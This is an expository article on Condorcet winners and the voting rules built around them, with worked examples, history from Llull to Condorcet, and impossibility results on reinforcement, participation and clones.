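# Condorcet winners and the voting rules that elect them

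## Condorcet winners and majority cycles

A Condorcet winner is a candidate whom a majority of voters prefers to each other candidate in one-on-one comparisons. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), a French mathematician and political philosopher who studied the idea in the 1780s. With two candidates, the Condorcet winner is whoever gets more votes. With three or more, common counting methods may eliminate the Condorcet winner early, or there may not be one. Voting theorists have built a family of voting rules around the idea, but they still disagree about whether it deserves that much weight.

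### From rankings to head-to-head counts

Counters can find a Condorcet winner from a single set of ranked ballots, without a separate election for every pair of candidates. For each pair, they check which candidate each voter ranked higher. With n candidates there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so five candidates make ten pairs.

To find the margin of X over Y, counters take the ballots that put X higher and subtract those that put Y higher. X beats Y head-to-head if this margin is positive. Many voters rank only some of the candidates, and Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, treats unranked candidates as tied at the bottom of the ballot. A ballot that ranks only Red therefore counts for Red against both Purple and Blue, but doesn't affect the margin between Purple and Blue.

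Those three colours come from a small invented election in a primer by a law professor and an economist, Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Red | Purple | Blue |
| 25% | Purple | Red | Blue |
| 30% | Blue | Purple | Red |

The second and third groups rank Purple above Red, so Purple beats Red 55 to 45. Purple also beats Blue 70 to 30, because the first and second groups rank it above Blue. Since it beats both rivals, Purple is the Condorcet winner.

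Most American elections would still elect Red. Under plurality rule, each voter names one candidate and the largest total wins, which here is Red's 45%. Instant-runoff voting (IRV), usually called ranked-choice voting in the US, counts the same rankings in rounds. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the counters eliminate the candidate with the fewest, pass those ballots to their next choice, and repeat until someone has a majority. Purple has the fewest first choices and is eliminated first. Purple's ballots pass to Red, who beats Blue 70 to 30. The counters never use the second choices of Red's and Blue's voters, who make up three quarters of the electorate and all rank Purple second. A separate runoff between the top two, as in French presidential elections, would also elect Red.

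Blue loses to both of the others, so it is the Condorcet loser. Plurality rule can elect a Condorcet loser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example in which 8 of 21 voters put A first, 7 put B first and 6 put C first, so A wins. But the other 13 voters all put A last, so A would lose 13 to 8 to either opponent. IRV cannot elect a Condorcet loser, because the winner of its last round has beaten at least one rival head-to-head.

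A voting rule meets the Condorcet winner criterion, or is Condorcet-consistent, if it elects the Condorcet winner, and only that candidate, whenever one exists. There is never more than one Condorcet winner because, as Vlek notes in *Duncan Black*, two would each have to beat the other. A single counterexample is enough to show that a rule fails the criterion, and the Red, Purple and Blue election shows that both plurality rule and IRV fail it.

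### Majorities in a circle

Condorcet himself found the difficulty with all this. Foley and Maskin illustrate it with a second election:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | x | y | z |
| 34% | y | z | x |
| 31% | z | x | y |

Here x beats y by 66 to 34 and y beats z by 69 to 31, but z beats x by 65 to 35. Each candidate loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner, and the three results form a majority cycle.

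The cycle can occur even though each voter's ranking is consistent, because the three majorities consist of different people. The first and third groups prefer x to y, the first and second prefer y to z, and the second and third prefer z to x. Every voter is in the majority twice and in the minority once. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that it is safe to speak of "the majority" as one fixed body of people only when there is a single question with two possible answers.

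A cycle can leave out some of the candidates. Suppose a fourth candidate, w, joins this race and every voter ranks w last. There is still no Condorcet winner, but w clearly should not win. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. Here it consists of x, y and z, which excludes w. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate, as it does with Purple in the Red, Purple and Blue election.

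There is always exactly one smallest qualifying group. At least one group qualifies, because the full list of candidates does so trivially. If two qualifying groups each had a member outside the other, those two members would have to beat each other, which is impossible. So of any two qualifying groups, one contains the other, and only one group can be the smallest.

A Condorcet-consistent rule still needs a way to choose a winner when there is a cycle, and several rules provide one. Public elections would seldom need it, since cycles are rare on real ballots.

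### Voters along a line

One reason to expect few cycles is a theorem that the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. It concerns single-peaked preferences. If the candidates are placed along a line, say from left to right, a voter's preferences are single-peaked when she likes each candidate less than the one before as she moves away from her favourite in either direction. Her favourite can be anywhere on the line, but she cannot rank the far left first, the far right second and the centre last.

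Black's theorem is that if all voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, a Condorcet winner exists and is the favourite of the median voter. Foley and Maskin's proof is short:

1. Let x be the median voter's favourite. More than half of the voters have a favourite at x or to the left of x, and more than half have one at x or to the right.
2. Take any candidate y to the right of x. Everyone whose favourite is at x or to its left has to pass x before reaching y, and so prefers x to y.
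3. Those voters are more than half, so x beats y.
4. The same argument, reversed, works for any candidate to the left of x.

In the passage quoted in the web post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*, Black considers a committee with an odd number n of members. The median is then the favourite of member (n+1)/2, counting along the line, so it cannot fall between two members.

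In the colours example, the order from left to right is Blue, Purple, Red. Blue's voters make up 30% of the total, and adding Purple's brings it to 55%, so the median voter is one of Purple's. The cycle doesn't fit on any line, because single-peaked voters never rank the middle of three candidates last, and x, y and z are each ranked last on about a third of the ballots.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that Black's guarantee is lost once two or more dimensions separate the candidates. For example, if x, y and z are at the corners of a triangle, with one group of voters near each corner and each group leaning slightly towards the next corner round, the cycle reappears. Caplin and Nalebuff prove a weaker result for several dimensions. Under certain conditions on the electorate, no rival can win a 64% majority against the mean (average) voter's favourite,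 though a rival could still win 60%.

The theorem also takes the candidates as given, so it does not predict that politicians will move to the centre. That is a separate claim about party competition under plurality rule, which people often confuse with the theorem.

### From Llull to Condorcet

Pairwise counting is about five centuries older than Condorcet. Ramon Llull (c. 1232–1316), a Mallorcan missionary and theologian, described it in three texts on church elections. *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (Hägele and Pukelsheim, 2001) transcribes and translates all three. In the clearest, a tract written between 1274 and 1283, sixteen members of a religious chapter elect one of their number as prelate, which makes 120 pairs. For each pair, the two candidates leave the hall and the others declare under oath which of them is worthier. The winner gets a dot beside his letter in a table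 (both get one if they tie), and the person with the most dots takes office. In Llull's novel *Blaquerna* (1283), nuns choose an abbess by what seems to be the same method, though the instruction to elect the candidate with "the most votes in the most cells" leaves some doubt.

Llull's best-dated text, written in Paris on 1 July 1299, uses a different procedure. Two candidates stand up, the electors choose between them, the loser sits down and the winner faces the next in line. Nine candidates need only eight votes, against 36 if every pair is compared. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, observe that a Condorcet winner would still win, since no other candidate can beat them. A cycle, however, would go unnoticed because most pairs are never compared, and the order in which the candidates stood would then decide the result. In Foley and Maskin's cycle of x, y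 and z, the last candidate to stand always wins. If x and y stand first, x beats y and then loses to z, and the other two orders work the same way. McLean and colleagues take Llull's move to the shorter procedure as a sign that he never discovered cycles.

The rival idea, now called the Borda count, is nearly as old. In the 1430s the churchman Nicholas of Cusa, who probably copied out the 1299 text, proposed it for electing the Holy Roman Emperor. Each elector would give one point to his last choice, two to the next, and so on up. The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's contemporary and opponent.

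Condorcet published his *Essai sur l'application de l'analyse à la probabilité des décisions rendues à la pluralité des voix* in 1785. Swetz and Barnett, in *Mathematical Treasures*, describe it as pioneering in its use of probability to understand social questions. Its title reflects the view that there is a right answer and voters are fallible judges of it. McLean and colleagues trace this view back to Llull, for whom the right answer was God's will. Most present-day arguments about the Condorcet criterion treat votes as preferences instead.

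### Should the Condorcet winner win?

With two candidates, almost everyone agrees that the one with more votes should win. Foley and Maskin's main argument is that the Condorcet criterion extends this principle to elections with more candidates. If a rule elects Red instead of Purple, 55% of the voters would have preferred Purple. Every rule that is not Condorcet-consistent produces a result like this for some set of ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a related argument that a Condorcet winner is stable because it would defeat any challenger in a one-on-one majority vote.

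Foley and Maskin have a second argument, based on the economist Kenneth Arrow's principle of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Roughly, the principle says that a choice between two serious candidates should not depend on what voters think of a third. Suppose the 30% of voters who ranked Blue first change their ranking to Purple, Red, Blue. Purple now has 55% of first choices, so any sensible rule elects Purple. No voter has changed their mind about Purple and Red, so if Purple should beat Red on the new ballots, Red should not win on the old ones. Blue had an even weaker claim than Red, so Purple should have won on the old ballots too.

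This second argument works only when a Condorcet winner exists. Suppose a rule elects x in the cycle and y then withdraws. Now z beats x 65 to 35. Under any rule that follows the majority in two-way races, whichever candidate is elected from the cycle would lose to one of the other two if the third withdrew.

The oldest complaint against the criterion is that it ignores strength of feeling. If 51 people mildly prefer one option and 49 desperately want the other, the 51 win. Foley and Maskin concede the point. But the objection is to majority rule itself, since it applies even when there are only two options. Score voting takes strength of feeling into account by having voters grade each candidate and electing the one with the best average, but voters can then gain by exaggerating. In a five-voter example in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a single voter changes the winner by moving two of her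 grades by one point each.

A more specific challenge comes from the mathematician Donald Saari, and it uses an example of Condorcet's own with 81 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

Head to head, A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B has 39 first choices and 31 second choices, while A has 31 first choices and 39 second choices. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the Borda count gives B 109 points and A 101. Under any scoring system, A can finish ahead of B only if a second place earns more points than a first.

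Saari argues that B deserves to win. Thirty of the voters, ten each with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, form a symmetrical cycle, so in his view their votes should cancel out. So should those of three more voters, who form a cycle in the other direction. Of the remaining 48 voters, 28 prefer B to A and 20 prefer A to B. A's one-vote lead over B therefore comes entirely from the voters in these cycles. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki later proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule can disregard such groups in every election.

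Whether this argument is persuasive depends on whether one thinks C is relevant to the choice between A and B. The thirty voters' rankings cancel out when all three candidates are considered together, but these voters prefer A to B by 20 to 10. If C withdrew, A would beat B by 41 to 40 and would also win the Borda count. Siding with Saari means accepting that where voters place C is evidence about A and B, which anyone convinced by the argument from irrelevant alternatives will deny.

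The remaining objection, a political one, is that a Condorcet winner may be very few people's favourite. Foley and Maskin guess at how Ohio voters would have ranked three candidates for the US Senate in 2022 if the retiring Republican, Rob Portman, had run as an independent. They give Portman 16% of first choices, against 46% for the Republican JD Vance and 38% for the Democrat Tim Ryan. Portman is still the Condorcet winner under their rankings, beating Vance 54 to 46 and Ryan 62 to 38. In principle a Condorcet winner could have no first choices, for instance if voters split evenly among three other candidates and all ranked the winner second.

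Foley and Maskin consider a candidate like Portman a good compromise. A sceptic could answer that voters may rank a candidate second mainly because they oppose the remaining one, and that they look less closely at candidates they don't expect to win. Foley and Maskin attribute the American fixation on first choices partly to long experience with plurality rule, and suggest a ballot on which voters don't mark a first choice. Voters would instead choose between Ryan and Portman, between Ryan and Vance, and between Portman and Vance. Foley and Maskin list whether voters who understood Condorcet voting would embrace it as an open question.

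## How six rules choose when majorities form a cycle

Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze, Kemeny-Young and maximal lotteries all elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. They handle cycles differently, but most of them still agree until there are at least four candidates. In Foley and Maskin's three-candidate cycle, x beats y by 32 percentage points, y beats z by 38 and z beats x by 30. For three candidates, Condorcet proposed electing the one with the smallest loss, which here is x. Holliday points out that minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all do this in three-candidate elections without ties. So does Kemeny-Young, because overriding only the smallest margin is the least change that turns a three-way cycle into a ranking.

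### A four-candidate example

Suppose 54 voters rank A, B, C and D, with these head-to-head results:

| Winner | Loser | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 34 to 20 | 14 |
| D | A | 33 to 21 | 12 |
| C | D | 32 to 22 | 10 |
| B | C | 31 to 23 | 8 |
| A | B | 30 to 24 | 6 |
| B | D | 29 to 25 | 4 |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. This cycle includes all four candidates, so the Smith set does too.

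Ballots with these margins are easy to construct from pairs of voters. To give X a margin of 2 over Y and leave every other pair of candidates tied, take one voter who ranks X, Y, Z, W and another who ranks W, Z, X, Y. They agree about X and Y and disagree about every other pair. Seven such pairs of voters give A its margin of 14 over C, and six give D its margin of 12 over A. Constructing all the margins this way takes 54 voters. Holliday credits McGarvey (1953) with proving that any pattern of wins is possible and Debord (1987) with extending the proof to any set of margins. The only restriction is that if every voter ranks every candidate, the margins must be all even or all odd.

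The six rules give these results:

| Rule | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | The most head-to-head wins | A and B tie |
| Minimax | The smallest worst loss | B |
| Ranked pairs | A ranking that keeps the largest wins first | D |
| Schulze | The strongest chains of wins | B |
| Kemeny-Young | The ranking that overrides the smallest total margin | A |
| Maximal lotteries | Probabilities that no other lottery beats on average | A 2/11, B 6/11, D 3/11 |

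Examples in which the rules disagree this much have to be somewhat contrived. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018), by the rule's inventor, cites random simulations in which the Schulze rule and minimax gave the same result almost 99% of the time.

### Copeland and minimax

Copeland's rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951, elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. A head-to-head tie usually counts as half a win. Llull's chapter election was nearly the same, but a tie earned each candidate a full point. In the example, A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each.

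That tie was unavoidable, because Copeland's rule never settles a cycle on its own with three or four candidates unless a pair ties. In a three-candidate cycle, everyone has one win. Four candidates make six pairs, so if no pair ties there are six wins in total. Nobody has three, since that would make them the Condorcet winner. If only one candidate had two, the total could be at most five, so at least two candidates must share the lead. With five candidates the rule can settle a cycle, because one candidate may have three wins while nobody else has more than two.

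Minimax, which Paul Simpson proposed in 1969 and Gerald Kramer proposed separately in 1977, elects the candidate whose worst loss is smallest. A's worst loss is by 12, B's by 6, C's by 14 and D's by 10, so B wins. A Condorcet winner has no losses and so always wins.

Copeland's rule and Minimax can both be said to elect the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner, in two different senses that Holliday sets out. Copeland's rule counts the head-to-head results that would have to be reversed to make a candidate the Condorcet winner, which is one each for A and B and two each for C and D. Minimax counts the extra voters who would have to rank the candidate first, which is 7 for B, 11 for D, 13 for A and 15 for C.

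Copeland's rule ignores margins, so a win by two votes counts the same as a win by twenty. Minimax counts only each candidate's largest loss. It can therefore elect a Condorcet loser, because it ranks a candidate who loses to all three rivals by 5 votes above one who loses once by 6.

### Ranked pairs

The economist Nicolaus Tideman published ranked pairs in 1987. The counters sort the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest and go down the list. They lock in each result unless it would complete a cycle with results already locked, in which case they skip it. In the example:

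1. A over C, by 14: lock.
2. D over A, by 12: lock. The order so far is D, A, C.
3. C over D, by 10: skip, because D is already above C.
4. B over C, by 8: lock.
5. A over B, by 6: lock. The order is now D, A, B, C.
6. B over D, by 4: skip, because D is already above B.

D wins, even though it loses to both B and C. The rule skips those two defeats because larger majorities contradict them. C beats D by 10, but D beats A by 12 and A beats C by 14. B beats D by only 4, while D beats A by 12 and A beats B by 6.

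The procedure needs an extra rule when two margins are equal. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) tries every possible order of the equal margins and declares a tie among all the candidates who win under at least one of them. Suppose C had beaten D by 12 instead of 10, matching D's margin over A. If the counters take D's win over A first, D wins as before. If they take C's win over D first, they lock it and skip D's win over A. The final order is then A, B, C, D, so A and D tie. Tideman and Thomas Zavist refined the treatment of equal margins in 1989, after finding that the original version could go wrong when candidates had clones.

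### Schulze

Markus Schulze's rule, proposed in 1997, compares candidates by paths. A path from X to Y is a chain of pairwise results that starts with X and moves from one candidate to the next until it reaches Y. Its strength is the smallest margin in the chain. X finishes above Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X.

A beats B by 6. But B also has a path back to A: B beats C by 8, C beats D by 10 and D beats A by 12. The weakest link in this path is 8, so B finishes above A. The strongest paths for all the pairs are:

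| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| B | 8 | – | 8 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 6 | – | 10 |
| D | 12 | 6 | 12 | – |

A is the only candidate who beats B, so every path of wins to B ends with A's win by 6 and has strength at most 6. B's strongest path to each of the other candidates has strength 8, so B wins. The other comparisons put D second, A third and C last. Schulze proves that comparisons of strongest paths, unlike head-to-head results, never form a cycle.

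Ranked pairs and Schulze both let strong chains of wins overrule weak results. Ranked pairs elects D and Schulze elects B because they treat C's win over D differently. B's path to A depends on that win. Ranked pairs has already skipped it by the time it considers A and B, so B has no path to A and A's win over B stands. Schulze still counts it as a link, even though D has a stronger path to C than C has to D. The rules therefore differ on whether a majority overruled in one comparison can still be used in another. The argument for using it is that 32 voters still prefer C to D, and the argument against is that both rules rank D above C.

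When voters leave some candidates unranked, the winner can also depend on how the rule measures the strength of each pairwise result. A win by 40 votes to 35 has more votes behind it than a win by 30 to 5, but a much smaller margin. Schulze's definition allows either measure, and his model statute uses margins. If every voter ranks every candidate, all reasonable measures put the results in the same order.

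Debian, the volunteer project behind a free operating system, measures strength by the number of votes for the winning side. Its constitution uses the smaller margin only in the sense that, between two results with equal winning votes, the one with more votes against it is weaker. Options must first beat a default option, and those that fail drop out. The count then proceeds by elimination:

1. Find the options that no other option beats, directly or through a chain, without being beaten back in the same way. This is the Schwartz set, which is the same as the Smith set when no pair ties.
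2. Drop the weakest result between members of that set.
3. Repeat until no results are left inside the set. If one option remains it wins, and if several do, a designated person has a casting vote.

With the 54 ballots, the rule first drops B's win over D. The large cycle remains, so all four candidates stay in the set. The rule then drops A's win over B, which leaves no candidate with a win over B. B is now the only member of the set and wins, as in the comparison of paths.

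Debian adopted the rule in June 2003 by 144 votes to 16, according to Schulze. Gentoo, another Linux project, was using it for elections to both its council and its foundation as of May 2024. In October 2026, Schulze counted more than 200 organisations using it, with over four million members in total. The membership figure overstates how many people vote this way. It includes the Association for Computing Machinery and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which have nearly 600,000 members between them but are on his list because they use the method in managing conference reviews.

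### Kemeny-Young and its link to ranked pairs

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed the Kemeny-Young rule in 1959, and Peyton Young later developed the case for it. The rule compares every possible ranking of the candidates. Whenever a ranking puts X above Y although Y beats X, the rule adds Y's margin over X to that ranking's total. It elects the candidate at the top of the ranking with the smallest total.

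Four candidates have 24 possible rankings, but a shortcut from Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-Orderings*, leaves only five to check. If a ranking puts a candidate directly below someone they beat, swapping the two removes one override and affects no other pair. The best ranking must therefore be one in which each candidate beats the next:

| Ranking | Overridden margins | Total | Total of squares |
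|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| D, A, B, C | 10, 4 | 14 | 116 |
| B, D, A, C | 10, 6 | 16 | 136 |
| B, C, D, A | 14, 6 | 20 | 232 |
| C, D, A, B | 14, 8, 4 | 26 | 276 |

The first ranking, A, B, C, D, has the smallest total, so A wins. It also contradicts the voters least often. The 54 voters each compare six pairs, and of those 324 comparisons, this ranking goes against 147, while D, A, B, C goes against 149. The search can become very slow with more candidates, since ten candidates have more than 3.6 million rankings.

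In the last column of the table, the overridden margins are squared before they are added. This changes the ranking with the smallest total to D, A, B, C, which is also the ranking that ranked pairs produces. Aazami and Bray generalise this by raising each overridden margin to a power p. The rule is Kemeny-Young when p is 1 and ranked pairs when p is large enough.

The proof depends on how quickly powers grow. If all the margins are different and none is zero, then for every large enough p, the largest margin raised to the power p exceeds the sum of all the smaller margins raised to the same power. The same is true of each smaller margin and those below it. The ranking with the smallest total penalty must therefore respect the largest margin, even if that means overriding many smaller ones. It must also respect each of the other margins, taken from largest to smallest, unless doing so would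 conflict with the larger margins already respected, which is how ranked pairs builds its ranking.

In this election the winner switches from A to D at a p of about 1.37. The result depends on whether overriding one majority of 12 is worse than overriding two, of 10 and 4. Under Kemeny-Young it isn't, because the two smaller majorities add up to 14, which is more than 12. Ranked pairs treats overriding the 12 as worse because 12 is more than 10, and the 4 doesn't affect the comparison.

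Aazami and Bray also show that the penalty for an override must be a power of the margin, up to a constant, if three conditions hold: the penalty depends continuously on the margin, it never falls as the margin grows, and the ranking stays the same when every margin is multiplied by the same number. These conditions don't determine the power p, so they don't settle the choice between A and D.

They exclude B. Any ranking with B on top overrides A's win by 6 and at least one of the three results in the cycle of A, C and D, the smallest of which is 10. For every positive p, that carries a larger penalty than the ranking D, A, B, C, which overrides 10 and 4. Minimax and Schulze elect B because they are based on how serious the objections to a single winner are. Kemeny-Young and ranked pairs must rank every candidate, and putting B first raises the penalty for ranking the others.

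### Maximal lotteries

In the example, whichever candidate wins, a majority would have preferred someone else. Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in 1984, address this by assigning each candidate a probability of winning and then drawing the winner at random.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes the maximal lottery rule as a game. Two players each name a candidate in secret, and the player whose candidate wins head-to-head collects the margin of victory from the other. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players should name that candidate. In a cycle, any predictable choice can be beaten, as in rock, paper, scissors, so a player needs to choose at random. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for naming each candidate that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent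 names. One always exists, and a computer can find it quickly by linear programming.

With three candidates in a cycle there is a shortcut: each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Leave C out for the moment. A beats B by 6, B beats D by 4 and D beats A by 12. A's share is therefore 4, B's is 12 and D's is 6, which gives probabilities of 2/11, 6/11 and 3/11. The remaining question is whether C could beat this mix:

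| Opponent | From A (2/11) | From B (6/11) | From D (3/11) | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −36/11 | +36/11 | 0 |
| B | +12/11 | 0 | −12/11 | 0 |
| C | +28/11 | +48/11 | −30/11 | +46/11 |
| D | −24/11 | +24/11 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery breaks even against A, B and D and beats C by about 4.2 votes on average, so C gets no chance. No other lottery can beat it either, since the result against a mix of candidates is an average of the rows in the table. Always electing B would lose to A by 6 votes.

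Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training language models so that the probabilities of their answers approach a maximal lottery based on people's preferences. They argue that the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, behaves like a Borda count and can therefore favour one answer even when most people prefer another.

The obvious objection to using this rule in an election is that a random draw can decide the winner. D has a better than one in four chance of taking office here, and B's supporters would have to accept losing because of an unlucky draw. The draw matters only when there is no Condorcet winner, but it can then give the candidates similar chances even when the other rules pick a clear winner. In Foley and Maskin's cycle, x has a 38% chance, y 30% and z 32%, although minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny-Young all elect x outright. If the three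 margins had been equal, each candidate would have a one-third chance, but the other rules would produce a three-way tie, which the organisers would probably have to break by drawing lots anyway.

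## What has been proved about the rules

In the four-candidate election, A, B and D each win under at least one rule, and nobody can tell from the ballots alone which rule is right. Voting theorists therefore study how a rule behaves across all possible elections. Some of their proofs cover every Condorcet-consistent rule, including any not yet invented.

### Two groups of voters

Suppose a town counts its two districts separately and the same candidate wins both. One would expect that candidate to win the town. The reinforcement test makes this exact: if the districts share any winners, then exactly those shared winners must win when officials count all the ballots together. Plurality rule and the Borda count pass, because a candidate's total for the town is the sum of the district totals. Every Condorcet-consistent rule fails. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice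 Among Three Candidates*, give a nine-voter proof that they credit to Keyvan Kardel. With the candidates renamed, it uses these ballots:

| Group | Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | A, C, B |
| First | 2 | C, B, A |
| First | 2 | B, A, C |
| Second | 2 | A, B, C |
| Second | 1 | B, A, C |

In the first group, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by 4 to 2. The three candidates are in identical positions, so a rule that treats them alike declares a three-way tie. In the second group, A beats both rivals and wins alone. A is the only candidate who wins in both groups, so reinforcement requires A to win overall. But among all nine voters, B beats both A and C by 5 to 4, so a Condorcet-consistent rule has to elect B.

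Breaking the tie in the first group doesn't avoid the contradiction. Whichever candidate wins the tie-break still loses head-to-head to one rival. Adding two voters who rank the winner first and that rival second, and one who ranks the rival first and the winner second, leads to the same contradiction.

An earlier proof by Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick required 13 voters. Brandt and his co-authors reduced this to eight with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. They also found a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies reinforcement for up to seven voters, so eight is the minimum. If the rule must also treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, five voters are enough for the proof.

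How much this failure matters depends on the dispute over Saari's example. Reinforcement treats the six tied voters as if they had cancelled out, although four of them prefer B to A. Anyone who thinks those four votes should count will consider the failure an acceptable tradeoff.

Kemeny-Young avoids the clash by applying reinforcement to whole rankings. The number of pairwise preferences that a ranking contradicts in the town is the sum of the numbers in the two districts, so a ranking that contradicts the fewest in each district also contradicts the fewest in the town. Among the nine voters, the first group produces a tie between A > C > B, C > B > A and B > A > C, while the second group produces A > B > C. The groups have no ranking in common, so reinforcement doesn't restrict the combined result, and the rule can elect B.

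For an election to a single office this is less of an escape than it sounds. A candidate can still win both districts outright under Kemeny-Young and lose the town, if the districts disagree about the order of the losers:

| District | Ballots | Kemeny-Young ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First, 16 voters | 7 A, B, C; 6 B, C, A; 3 C, A, B | A, B, C |
| Second, 22 voters | 8 A, C, B; 7 B, A, C; 7 C, B, A | A, C, B |
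| Together, 38 voters | All of the above | B, A, C |

In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977; journal version 1978), Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny-Young is the only rule for choosing rankings that treats all candidates alike, satisfies reinforcement for rankings, and respects neighbouring pairs. The last condition means that the rule never puts a candidate directly below someone they beat, and that if two neighbours tie, it accepts them in either order.

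### The most likely ranking

A different case for Kemeny-Young goes back to Condorcet's view of voters as fallible judges. Suppose there is a true ranking of the candidates, and each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half. If the errors are independent, and a ranking contradicts D of the voters' N pairwise judgements, the probability of those judgements given that ranking is

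p^(N − D) × (1 − p)^D.

Since 1 − p is smaller than p, this is largest when D is smallest, so the Kemeny-Young ranking is the most likely one. Independent errors can sometimes make a voter's judgements circular, but excluding such cases scales all the probabilities equally and doesn't affect the comparison. In the 54-voter election, the ranking A, B, C, D contradicts two fewer judgements than D, A, B, C. If voters are right 60% of the time, the ballots are (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25, times as likely under the first ranking as under the second.

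Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with this method of finding the most likely ranking, but corrects him by showing that the candidate at the top of that ranking is not always the one most likely to be best. The Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate. In Condorcet's example, 81 voters make 243 pairwise judgements. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 170 of them and B, A, C with 169, which slightly favours A. But A is also best if the true ranking is A, C, B, which agrees with 113, and B is also best if it is B, C, A, which agrees with 130. If all rankings are equally likely beforehand, B is more likely to be best when p, the chance that a judgement is correct, is below about 51.5%, and A is more likely when p is higher.

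The model suits a panel judging a question of fact better than an electorate with conflicting interests. Even for a panel, it is odd to assume that two nearly equal candidates are as easy to tell apart as the best and the worst.

Kemeny-Young is also hard to compute. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that finding either the ranking or just its winner is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues proved in 2001 that finding the ranking is hard even with four voters. The difficulty comes from the number of candidates. Five candidates have only 120 possible rankings, so a computer can check them all quickly, even if millions of people vote.

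### When voting backfires

Participation requires that no voter gets a worse result by casting a sincere ballot than by not voting. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates, every Condorcet-consistent rule that always names a single winner violates participation. His proof used 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) reduced this to 12.

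Their argument starts with ten voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | D, C, A, B |
| 3 | B, D, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B, D |

Suppose a rule satisfies both conditions. If a new voter ranks the current winner first, that candidate must still win, and the same is true if a voter who ranks the winner last goes home. The rest is a matter of adding and removing voters until these requirements contradict the Condorcet criterion:

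1. Swapping the names A and D, and the names B and C, gives the same set of ballots. It is therefore enough to consider the case where A or B wins.
2. Add two voters who rank A, B, C, D. The winner must still be A or B, or one of the newcomers would have done better to stay at home.
3. Suppose the winner is now A. Remove two of the B, D, C, A voters and add one who ranks A, C, D, B. A must still win, but C now beats every rival by 6 to 5.
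4. Suppose instead that the winner after step 2 is B. Remove one D, C, A, B voter and two C, A, B, D voters. The winner must now be B or D, since D is the only candidate whom the C, A, B, D voters like less than B.
5. If it is B, add two voters who rank B, A, D, C. B must still win, but A now beats B and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.
6. If it is D, remove one A, B, C, D voter and add three who rank D, C, B, A. D must still win, but B now beats A and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.

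No step of the proof involves more than 12 voters. The proof also covers elections with more than four candidates, because every voter can rank the extra ones at the bottom. Twelve is the smallest number of voters for which the impossibility holds, because the solver found a rule for four candidates that elects Condorcet winners and satisfies participation with up to 11 voters. This rule is a look-up table with about 1.2 million entries, and it chooses a minimax winner in 99.8% of them. With four candidates, minimax can violate participation with only seven voters and Kemeny-Young with only four, however ties are broken.

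Elections with three candidates are an exception. Moulin showed that minimax then satisfies participation if a fixed order of the candidates breaks any ties. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny-Young agree with minimax in these elections, so his result applies to them too. Conversely, Brandt, Dong and Peters proved that with three candidates, among Condorcet-consistent rules whose result stays the same when every ballot is duplicated, only those that always choose from the minimax winners can satisfy participation.

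Moulin's theorem is an argument for the Borda count or plurality rule, where a ballot can only help the candidates it ranks higher against those it ranks lower. It is not an argument for IRV, which also violates participation. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams coined the name "no-show paradox" for IRV's failure. Moulin's theorem shows only that there are sets of ballots for which a voter would do better by not voting. To gain by staying at home on purpose, a voter would need to know a great deal about everyone else's ballots.

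### Clones

Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other, such as two nominees of one party. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether any particular candidate outside the group wins, or whether someone in the group wins. Tideman proposed this test in 1987. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports that he recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

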